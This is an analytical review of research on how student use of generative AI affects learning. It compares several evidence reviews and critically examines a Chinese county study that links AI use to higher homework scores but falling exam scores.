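*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) examined the 818 papers in a Stanford University repository as of October 2025. Only 20 gave strong evidence about cause and effect, and 14 of those concerned students' own use of AI. Seven of these 14 studies took place in universities and seven in high schools, none of them in the United States.

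The shortage is partly one of quality. About 8 percent of the 818 papers, or roughly 65, were randomized trials, but only 18 of those trials were among the 20 selected studies. The count also depends on where the team looked, because the repository consists mostly of preprints that use the term "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and could miss a good trial in an education journal.

Four of the 20 studies measured literacy, which included reading and language arts as well as writing. Fesler and colleagues conclude that AI improved students' work on practice problems, programming projects and writing tasks while they had it, but that results were mixed once they worked without it.

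The figure of 20 is out of date. The repository doubled between January and September 2025, and Deming found dozens of new trials and other well-designed studies in 2026. The count reflects what researchers knew in late 2025, when many schools were already choosing AI tools.

Contractor and Reyes pooled a smaller set of results, all from randomized experiments. They placed their Middlebury results alongside 22 other estimates from 13 experiments, and the average effect on learning was 0.18 standard deviations. They cite a median effect of 0.10 across 747 trials of educational programs, so 0.18 would be a worthwhile gain.

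However, the average combines gains and losses. High school students who practiced math with an ordinary version of GPT-4 later scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam taken without it, while an AI tutor built around a course text raised exam scores by 0.34. Contractor and Reyes observe that the losses often come from settings where AI could do the practice for the student. That fits the pessimistic account of AI drafting, although these experiments also differed in subjects, students and tests.

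They found only two other studies that tested whether learning lasted. One was the cover-letter research by Lira and colleagues, and the other tested people a week later on modifying computer code.

None of the four overall figures is specific to argumentative writing:

| Review | Overall figure | Writing | Argument | Tests without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deming | 49 of 75 studies positive | Combined with learning and feedback | Not separated | Not separated |
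| Bartoš and colleagues | 0.196 SD from 1,840 effects | Combined with other subjects | Not separated | Not separated |
| Fesler and colleagues | 20 causal studies out of 818 | At most 4, including reading | Not separated | Some, with mixed results |
| Contractor and Reyes | 0.18 SD, from 13 other experiments | Combined with other subjects | Not separated | Learning measured, but rarely after a delay |

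### Exam records from a Chinese county

Most students use AI without a researcher choosing the tool or setting a time limit. By mid-2025, up to 84 percent of American high school students used it for schoolwork, including essays, according to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) examines this kind of everyday use in a county in central China.

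In a June 2025 survey, 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90 percent of one county's secondary students, reported the month they first used generative AI and how many hours a week they used it. Teachers asked them to check the registration dates in their apps, but nobody verified that they had. The local education bureau supplied homework scores, the time between opening and submitting each assignment, and monthly closed-book exam scores going back as far as September 2022.

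About 80 percent of students had started using AI by the time of the survey. Strömberg and colleagues compared the change in each new user's scores with the change among students who never used it. If a user's exam score fell from 100 to 80 while the scores of similar non-users fell from 100 to 99, the estimated effect would be −19. This method allows users and non-users to start at different levels, but it assumes that their scores would have changed in the same way without AI.

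The results below are percentages of the average score among students not yet using AI:

| Outcome | Change | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% | 6–10 months |
| Homework time | −19 minutes, from about 64 | 6–10 months |
| Monthly exams, all subjects | −20% | 6–10 months |
| Social sciences | −27% | 6–10 months |
| Science and math | −22% | 6–10 months |
| English | −17% | 6–10 months |
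| Chinese | −9% | 6–10 months |
| High school entrance exam | −24% | 2 years or more |
| College entrance exam | −18% | 2 years or more |

Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, a huge effect for education research. It looks especially large because students' averages across seven to nine subjects vary less than their scores in any one subject. The loss was 0.84 standard deviations in math and about 0.44 (9 ÷ 20.6) in Chinese. Even the loss in Chinese was larger than any effect in the Middlebury experiment's main results.

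Commentators have sometimes overstated the findings. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, writes that "overall student performance" on the high school entrance exam fell by 24 percent. The 24 percent estimate applies only to students who had used AI for at least two years, while the average loss across all users was about 7 percent on each entrance exam.

### What everyday use adds to the experiments

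AI users in the Chinese county cut their homework time by almost a third, whereas AI didn't change how long the Middlebury students worked. The losses in one study may therefore be compatible with the gains in the other.

The homework records support this explanation. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished assignments in under 50 minutes on average, faster than the quickest non-users. These students got high homework scores but low exam scores, which Strömberg and colleagues interpret as a sign that AI did their homework. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored about the same as them in exams.

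The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't show that more time would have protected the others, because students chose how long to spend. They also found that users who reported five or more hours of AI use a week lost 30 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who reported an hour or less, but students chose those hours too.

The strongest third of students lost more (24 percent) than the weakest third (16 percent). This result doesn't fit well with the pessimistic prediction that weaker writers will rely on AI most and lose most. Strong students may have had more to lose in exams that tested what they would otherwise have practiced.

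In the same records, the full drop took about six months to appear in monthly exam scores and two years to appear in entrance exam scores. Homework scores rose in the meantime, which can hide the damage. An experiment that ends after a week could miss such a decline.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the penalty

Illness or an ordinary loss of motivation is unlikely to explain most of the decline in AI users' scores, although a student who loses interest in school might stop studying and start using AI in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues found that users and non-users had nearly identical scores and trends before the users started using AI, and that only five students without AI saw their scores fall by more than 20 percent over six months.

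The students' reported starting dates are harder to explain. One analysis follows students who said they began using generative AI in October 2022, and estimates that using it had lowered their exam scores by roughly 25 percent by early 2023. But OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, and none of the county's five most popular chatbots existed that October. Some students may have misremembered the date or counted an older homework app as AI.

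Strömberg and colleagues argue that if students reported start dates that were too early, this would only make the effect seem slower to appear. That doesn't explain why these students' scores had already fallen so far when they would have needed a VPN to reach ChatGPT from mainland China. The problem also affects the entrance exam estimates, because only students who said they had started by June 2023 could have had two years of use, and Doubao, one of the county's most popular chatbots, didn't launch until that August.

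The harm to exam scores was largest in politics and geography, even though students most often reported using AI for math (66 percent) and English (55 percent), compared with 30 to 40 percent for each other subject. If AI lowers exam scores by doing the homework in a subject, the harm should have been largest in math and English. Politics and geography exams may depend more on material that students memorize while doing homework.

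Users also saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, about 5 or 6 percent of their study time. Strömberg and colleagues think that users probably also outsourced other schoolwork, and that practice is worth more than the same time spent on ordinary study. Both ideas are plausible, but the exam records can't confirm either.

Some of the background data look wrong. About half of the families reportedly earned less than 500 yuan (about $70) a month, but the county's economic output per person is almost $500 a month. The exam estimates don't depend on income, but the researchers use the background data to show that users and non-users were similar.

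The direction of the main result is believable, especially since the randomized math experiment also found that students did better in practice but worse on the later exam. The size of the effect is much less certain. Repeating the analysis in a second county, with app records instead of remembered dates, would be a valuable check.

### Why the exams say little about drafting

Strömberg and colleagues had no record of what students asked AI to do. Students would count as the same kind of user whether they got an answer to a geometry problem, an explanation of a poem or a finished essay. The researchers inferred outsourcing from short homework times and high scores, which can't show whether AI wrote an outline or a paragraph.

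The entrance exams include essay questions, but the study reports only total scores for each subject. The smaller loss in Chinese might mean that writing in a first language is fairly resistant to harm from AI, but it might equally hide a large loss in essay marks. If the essay carried 40 percent of the marks in a Chinese exam, a 9 percent fall in the total could mean that essay marks fell by more than 20 percent while other marks stayed the same, or that essay marks didn't fall at all.

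A separate essay mark would still combine argument with vocabulary, handwriting and knowledge of literature, but it would make these records much more useful for judging whether students can still argue on their own. The province probably has such marks already, because two graders independently score each written question on the entrance exams before anyone adds up the total.
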